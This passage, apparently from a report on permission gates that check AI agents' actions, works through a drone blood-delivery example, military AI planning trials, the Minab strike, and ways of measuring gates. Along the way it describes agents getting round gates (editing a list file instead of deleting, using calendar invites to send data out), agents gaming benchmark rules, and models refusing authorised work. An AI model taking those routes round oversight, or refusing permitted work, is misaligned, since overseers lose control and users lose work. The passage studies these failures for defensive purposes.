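Two other benchmarks that Pochampally cites suggest that models are too cautious. In SteerBench-Work, models judging a proposed action wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work. In AgentBoundary, they often refused authorised actions that merely looked risky. This seems to conflict with the Reddit complaints, in which users objected much more to agents that didn't ask. This may be partly because models ask less when they act than when they judge, so a model that seems too cautious in a test can still act recklessly in real work.

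Each needless question takes somebody's time, and it also delays every other question in the queue. If questions reach one reviewer at random and review times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives

average time to an answer = average review time / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

Suppose a duty manager needs 4 minutes per question. With 3 questions an hour, the manager is busy 20% of the time and an answer takes 5 minutes on average. With 12 an hour, that rises to 80% of the time and an answer takes 20 minutes, which is well after D3's take-off slot has closed. Removing unnecessary questions therefore gets the necessary ones answered sooner. It also reduces the risk that a tired manager starts approving everything.

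Besides widening grants where mistakes are cheap, an organisation can make the wait less costly by letting reversible preparation continue while the person decides.

### What a reviewer can check at machine speed

The US Air Force encountered the reviewer's problem in 2025 during a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built AI planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with that of military staff.

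In DASH-2, human staff and AI tools matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A general on the project concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

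Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" after two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true if the staff also made many mistakes. Henley adds that one adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. That suggests many of the errors had a common cause, in which case a gate could catch them with one written precondition.

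DASH-3 used harder problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for people. People took about 19 minutes.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the Air Force judged the plans itself. The official account leaves out who the judges were, what made a plan viable, how many plans they scored, and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. It doesn't name the company behind the best tool, and it gives a score only for that tool, although seven teams took part. This favours the machines because it compares the best of several tools with people in general.

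In a follow-up interview with Breaking Defense, the colonel in charge also cautioned that the Air Force had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, set a one-hour limit and put the staff under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but people forgot the material under pressure, while the best tools retained it. The colonel added that the winning company had reworked all the data beforehand so that its tool could read it, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

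The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of the known error in DASH-2. Staff introduced weather effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to handle clouds.

Even when 97% of plans are viable, reviewing the output is hard. If errors are independent, the chance that ten plans are all viable is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so about one batch of ten in four contains a bad plan. The volume is a bigger obstacle. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a reviewer would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output.

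Ordinary code can check fuel, range and timing for far more plans than a person could. It can also test whether each weapon works in the forecast weather, if someone has written the rule. A score can then rank the plans that pass, and the reviewer can spend several minutes on the best two or three. That time is best spent on questions the code can't settle, such as whether the plan serves the commander's purpose and whether the records identify the target correctly.

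Reviewers also need a sense of what a right answer looks like. Another general, in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, recommends narrow uses of AI because operators can still notice when a result looks odd. Reviewers need their own evidence too. JPL's rover drivers improved Claude's route because they had ground-level photographs that the model didn't have.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. According to press reports, US officials confirmed that the United States carried out the strike.

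*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation. US databases still listed the site as a military facility, although a wall appears to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. One analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir, which recommended it as a target for the first day.

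Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to confirm them. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch.

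Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames human intelligence work instead. It notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The two accounts differ on how much Maven contributed, but in both, the people approving the strike depended on an old record.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's Claude also worked with Maven, though The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, and that the use did not violate company policy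 because a human makes the final decision.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. Until the report is public, the explanation of what went wrong relies largely on unnamed officials.

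If the press accounts are right, having humans make the final decision gave little protection here, because they saw the same outdated record as the software. A gate could have held any target that lacked a recent comparison of satellite images, and searched other systems for notes that contradicted the record. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

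### Who decides in an emergency

Urgency is a common reason for skipping a check, so an organisation should decide in advance what an emergency changes. An emergency can change who may approve an action and which questions a reviewer sees first, but not physical limits such as how far a drone can fly on one charge.

The AI system should not be able to declare an emergency itself. Otherwise it could get an action approved by calling it urgent, and an agent under pressure to finish a task would have a reason to do so. For the blood bank, a doctor at the clinic could declare an emergency through the clinic's own login.

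Silence from the duty manager should not count as approval. If the manager doesn't answer within two minutes, the gate can call a deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the gate should use a default that depends on where the drone is. If the drone is on the ground, it should stay there and the blood should go by road. If it is in the air, it should follow the safe alternative for its stage of the flight without waiting for anyone.

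Sometimes the default is dangerous, for instance when the only road is flooded and a patient is bleeding. Hospitals face a similar problem with patient records, and many have a "break-glass" procedure that lets a doctor open a normally closed record by giving a reason. Someone reviews the access afterwards. The blood bank's operations director could likewise give the dispatcher an emergency grant to order one flight of up to 25 km if a clinic has declared an emergency, neither manager has answered, and every feasibility check passes. This is still delegated authority, because the director gave it beforehand.

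The argument against such a grant is that people come to depend on it. A blood bank short of managers might leave requests unanswered and rely on the grant instead. Reviewing every use the next morning, and suspending the grant if its use becomes routine, would limit this. Stopping an action needs much weaker safeguards than starting one, so any member of staff should be able to keep a drone on the ground.

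### The drone's final decision

Of the three problems with the dispatcher's proposal, the gate can fix only the battery problem by itself. Another drone of the same type, D1, is fully charged, so it has 800 Wh usable after the reserve. The trip needs 733 Wh at worst, which leaves 67 Wh. The blood bank lets the gate swap drones, so the gate puts D1 in the proposal and runs every check again. It sends the other two problems, the distance and the deadline, to the duty manager, who answers in 4 minutes.

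Whether the crew waits for the answer decides whether there is a flight at all. With the usual 6 minutes of loading and 3 minutes of checks, the two timetables are:

| | Loading waits for the manager | Loading goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Manager answers | 14:04 | 14:04 |
| Loading ends | 14:10 | 14:06 |
| Pre-flight check ends | 14:13 | 14:09 |
| Take-off slot, open until 14:10 | Missed | Met |

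Loading D1 therefore starts at once, but take-off has to wait for an order.

The manager doesn't need to see the whole calculation. The gate shows two options and what could go wrong with each:

| Option | Arrival | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| D1, with an order from the manager | 14:29 to about 14:32:30 with the usual loading time | Misses its slot if loading takes more than 7 minutes |
| Road courier | 14:40 | Certain to miss the 14:30 deadline |

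This choice depends on why the clinic asked for 14:30, so no formula can settle it. If the blood is for an operation at 15:00, the courier is early enough and the flight adds risk for no benefit. Suppose instead that the manager calls the clinic and learns that a patient is losing blood. The doctor wants the delivery as soon as possible and agrees to a new deadline of 14:35. The manager orders the flight under their own 25 km limit, naming D1, the 1.8 kg load and the clinic, and asks the courier to stand by.

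With the new deadline, the blood arrives in time if D1 takes off at any point within its slot, with the latest arrival at about 14:33:30. If the crew hasn't finished loading by 14:07, D1 can't make its slot and the blood goes by road. The drive takes 36 minutes, so the blood would arrive at about 14:43, three minutes later than if the courier had left at 14:04.

Loading ends at 14:06 and the pre-flight check at 14:09. The wind meter now shows 8 m/s, which would have kept D3 on the ground. The gate checks the battery again, confirms that the manager's order is still in effect and that the clinic still agrees to the landing, and releases D1.

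## Measuring whether the checks work

One correct decision about D1 doesn't show how often the blood bank's gate is right. To find out, an auditor needs four measurements:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False-accept rate | Bad actions the gate allows, as a share of all bad actions proposed |
| False-block rate | Good actions the gate stops, as a share of all good actions proposed |
| Delay | Time from the proposal to the gate's decision |
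| Coverage | Consequential actions that pass through the gate, as a share of all consequential actions |

A check can wrongly accept a bad action, meaning one that is infeasible or unauthorised, or wrongly block a good one. Both error rates should be reported, because a gate that blocks everything never accepts a bad action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found this problem when testing Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks the agent's commands. When they replaced that model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, false accepts fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false blocks on 224 permitted actions from another test rose from 23 to 134. Opus had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that needed a closer look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

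The reasons for blocks therefore need checking too. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of authorisation decisions, an AI judge classified 500 refusals and found that 359 cited authorisation, 50 had unrelated reasons and 91 were unclear. A gate that blocks a 24 km flight because it misread the load as 24 kg is right by accident, and will also block acceptable flights.

Delay matters because a block that arrives after the action has started cannot prevent it. One proposed measure counts only interventions made while the gate can still stop the action. If a gate blocks 190 of 200 bad actions but 15 of those blocks come too late, its false-accept rate is 12.5% (25 of 200), not 5%.

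### Why task success is a poor measure

An agent can finish its task after a false accept, a long delay, or working around a false block, or without going through the gate. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure any of the four quantities, which is why AuthorizationBench scored completion and authorisation separately.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined airline and retail tasks done by three models, including GPT-5. An AI judge flagged violations in between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. Some were false statements to customers, which a gate on actions would not catch, so the figures are not false-accept rates. In many tasks in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), an agent can reach the full goal only by breaking a rule, such as by releasing a payment that lacks an approval, so a perfect score on those tasks is evidence of a violation.

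### Actions that never reach the gate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of an earlier version of Claude Code's auto mode, meaning the share of actions it checked. They gave the agent 128 maintenance requests, many of them deliberately vague, and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode did not check file edits inside the project folder, and 93 of the actions were such edits, so its coverage was 63.2%. When the usual command for deleting an item was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the items, which had the same effect.

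Of the 142 bad actions, 51 bypassed the check and 91 reached it. The check allowed 64 of those 91, or 70.3%. For the user, the rate was worse:

overall false-accept rate = (51 + 64) / 142 = 81.0%

Even a perfect check would have let 36% of the bad actions through, because it never saw them.

A gate's log doesn't record actions that bypassed the gate. To find them, an auditor has to list every change in the system that the actions affect and check each one for a matching decision by the gate. At the blood bank, every take-off in the flight-control log should match one released order.

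### What the error rates mean in a day's work

Suppose agents send a gate 10,000 proposals a day, of which 2% are bad. The gate misses 5% of the bad ones and blocks 1% of the good ones:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Blocked | 190 | 98 | 288 |
| Proposed | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Ten bad actions pass the gate each day. Of the 288 blocked actions, 98 (34%) are good, even though the gate blocks only 1% of good actions. That share grows as bad actions become rarer. If only 0.2% of proposals were bad, the gate would block 19 bad actions and about 100 good ones, so 84% of its blocks would be mistakes.

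A single accuracy figure hides these differences. The gate in the table is correct 98.9% of the time, but a gate that allowed every action would be correct 98% of the time.

Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of bad ones. With the review, those rates were 0.4% and 17%. For the 10,000 proposals above, adding the review would prevent 794 false blocks a day and let through about 21 more bad actions. The review would be worthwhile only if a bad action did less than about 38 times as much harm as a false block.

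Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for any given information and false-accept rate, no rule can bring a gate's false-block rate below a certain minimum. A gate already at that minimum can reduce both errors only with better information.

Yang and colleagues found that a clear statement of the user's limits was this kind of information. The checkers in three coding products approved 54–93% of actions outside the user's intended scope when given the original requests. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. The researchers then added one statement of the limits to each request and had the products judge the same actions again. False accepts fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so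 limits written by a busy user would probably help less.

### One gate, several error rates

An error rate depends on the test cases as well as on the gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in a coding study. Other tests of the same product gave much worse results:

| Bad actions in the test | Number | Missed |
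|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands, tested by Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which the agent went too far, collected by Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Commands outside the scope of maintenance requests, tested by Yang and colleagues | 24 | 54% |
| Actions outside the scope of the same requests, including file edits, tested by Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the product, so the type of case explains only part of the spread. Some samples are also small. A result of 17% on 52 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. A company should measure its gate on cases that resemble its own work, including borderline ones.

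### What zero failures prove

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the error rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. Rafy's power-grid gate released no unsafe commands in 500 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 0.76%. With no failures in n trials, the upper end of this kind of interval is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

The formula for clean records gave 0.6% for 500 cases because it places the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A gate can falsely accept only unsafe commands, and 421 of the 500 were unsafe, so the upper limit on the false-accept rate is about 0.9%.

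A tester needs about 3 / p trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

Real operation rarely produces that many bad proposals. If the dispatcher made 40 proposals a day and 2% were bad, the blood bank would wait over 100 years for 30,000 bad ones. So its testers have to invent them, and the result applies only to the kinds of bad proposal they thought of.

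The trials also have to be independent. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks (72 scenarios, each run ten times) succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 runs were independent, the attack success rate could still be up to 0.4%. If every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, there would in effect be only 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. With auto mode off, Anthropic's latest models still resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, so the test shows little about what the gate added.

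### Testing against a different model of the world

A test can't find an error that it shares with the gate. The blood bank's gate assumes that D1 draws 1.2 kW on the way out. If D1 draws 1.4 kW in cold weather, the round trip in an 8 m/s wind would need 811 Wh, but D1 has only 800 Wh above its reserve. A test that used the gate's own figure would calculate 733 Wh and mark the flight as correctly released. Battery readings from real flights would expose the mistake. Rafy's gate likewise made errors only when the test used loads or line ratings that differed from the gate's.

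The correct answers should therefore come from another source, such as measurements, a more detailed simulator, or people who haven't seen the gate's rules. The tests should also include faults in everything the gate relies on:

| Fault | Test that the gate should stop | Similar case that it should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensor data | One wind meter is stuck at 5 m/s while another shows 13 m/s | Both meters show 5 m/s |
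| Outdated limit | The workshop has cut D1's load limit to 1.5 kg, and the load is 1.8 kg | The load is 1.4 kg |
| Withdrawn grant | The manager cancels the order one second before take-off | The manager cancels a different flight |
| Missing constraint | Freezing rain, which no rule mentions | Light rain, which D1 tolerates |
| Bypassing the gate | The dispatcher sends a take-off command straight to D1 | The same command with the gate's release |

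The last column shows whether a gate passes the tests by blocking everything. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) applies this idea to authority by testing the same operation with and without permission. Its strictest score requires correct decisions on all four cases in a group. One checker achieved this in 34 of 40 groups and another in none.

Testers should also check whether an agent can produce a forbidden result with a different tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires approval for emails to outsiders. An agent could instead add an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar would send that person the details. The rule should cover any action that sends information outside the organisation.

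Replaying old proposals is an easy way to compare two versions of a gate, but it may not predict how either will perform in use. As Ray points out, an agent may propose something different after a gate blocks it, and the old records don't contain those proposals.

### Recomputing what an agent claims

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) scores agents with an evaluator that is hidden from them. The benchmark tests agents that study power grids, not the checks on an agent's actions, but an auditor can use the same method to test those checks. The agent works with public tools, and a log records every call and result. The agent then submits its findings, any proposed fix and the fix's claimed effect. The evaluator recomputes the results and checks which findings the log supports, without using a language model as a judge.

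In the first trial, agents looked for the pairs of line failures that would cause the worst overloads on a standard grid with 39 buses. There were 1,035 possible pairs, and an agent could run an exact calculation on only 80 of them before naming 20. The evaluator calculated all 1,035. The table gives the average share of the true worst 20 across eight versions of the grid:

| Agent | Found by its own calculations | Reported with evidence |
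|---|---|---|
| Simple program that tries the most heavily loaded lines | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The simple program beat every language model. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between versions of the grid, so its average is uncertain. Command-R found some severe cases but submitted a report in only one of the eight runs. Another program named 20 plausible pairs without calculating any of them and received no credit. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads.

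The benchmark also defines a *false-safe rate*, the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's evidence-backed report. In this trial, 52 pairs counted as dangerous but a report could name only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate is useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating how often an agent would endanger a real grid.

The evaluator uses the same DC equations as the agents' own tool, so it catches unsupported claims but not low voltages or other dangers that those equations leave out.

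### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

After an incident, an auditor has to establish what the gate knew at the time, which may differ from what the databases contain now. Or proposes a minimum record for each decision, and the *Five-Plane* paper adds the chain of authority. For D1's flight, the record would include:

| What to record | Entry for D1 |
|---|---|
| Original proposal and every change | D3 at 14:00, changed to D1 by the gate |
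| Authority | The manager's order and the grant behind it |
| Evidence, with its source and time | Wind of 8 m/s from the meter at 14:09, load of 1.8 kg from the scale |
| Condition of the evidence | Age of each reading, whether the sensors were working |
| Limits and versions | 800 Wh usable, version numbers of the rules, software and AI model |
| Result of each check | 733 Wh needed, so the battery check passed |
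| Decision and reason | Released, all checks passed |
| Times | Proposal, manager's answer, gate's decision, take-off |
| Fallback | Courier on standby, abort points loaded into D1 |
| Outcome | Arrival time and battery level on return |

Recording the outcome lets the auditor compare the gate's predictions with what happened. Blocked proposals need records too, because without them nobody can count the false blocks. A good test of the records is to rerun the checks on the stored inputs for a random sample and see whether the decisions match.

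The log also needs protection against tampering. In a *hash chain*, each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing or deleting a record in the middle breaks the chain. The chain doesn't reveal deletion of the last record, because no later record refers to it. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one random record, the *Five-Plane* paper's chain detected 88.2% of the deletions. It detected all of them once the system also kept a separate signed copy of the latest fingerprint. Without that copy, the detection rate would be higher for a longer log because a random deletion would seldom hit the last record, but someone hiding a recent action would choose to delete that one.

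### Signs that a gate has stopped working

A broken gate can look like a quiet week. These signs should prompt an investigation:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The block rate falls to zero | A failed update makes the gate allow everything, or agents have found a way around it |
| Actions appear without a matching decision | Someone has a second login to the system |
| A sensor reading never changes | The sensor or its connection has failed |
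| Decisions arrive after the actions start | The gate is overloaded, or the system no longer waits for it |
| Reviewers approve everything within seconds | They have stopped reading the proposals |

A high approval rate may mean that reviewers are careless, or that most proposals are fine. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. To test reviewers' attention, it had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline suggests that long runs of requests make reviewers less attentive.

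A block rate of zero is also ambiguous. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits clearly and reran 384 tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, so a working gate would have had none to stop. When there are few proposals, a working gate may also block nothing by chance. The gate that blocks 288 of 10,000 proposals would almost never go a day without a block. At the same block rate, the blood bank, with 40 proposals a day, would see no blocks on about 31% of days. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only after three such days in a row.

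The blood bank can find out sooner by testing the gate every morning with a proposal it must refuse, such as a 3 kg load for a test drone without propellers. If the gate releases the proposal, the staff can ground the fleet before the first real flight.
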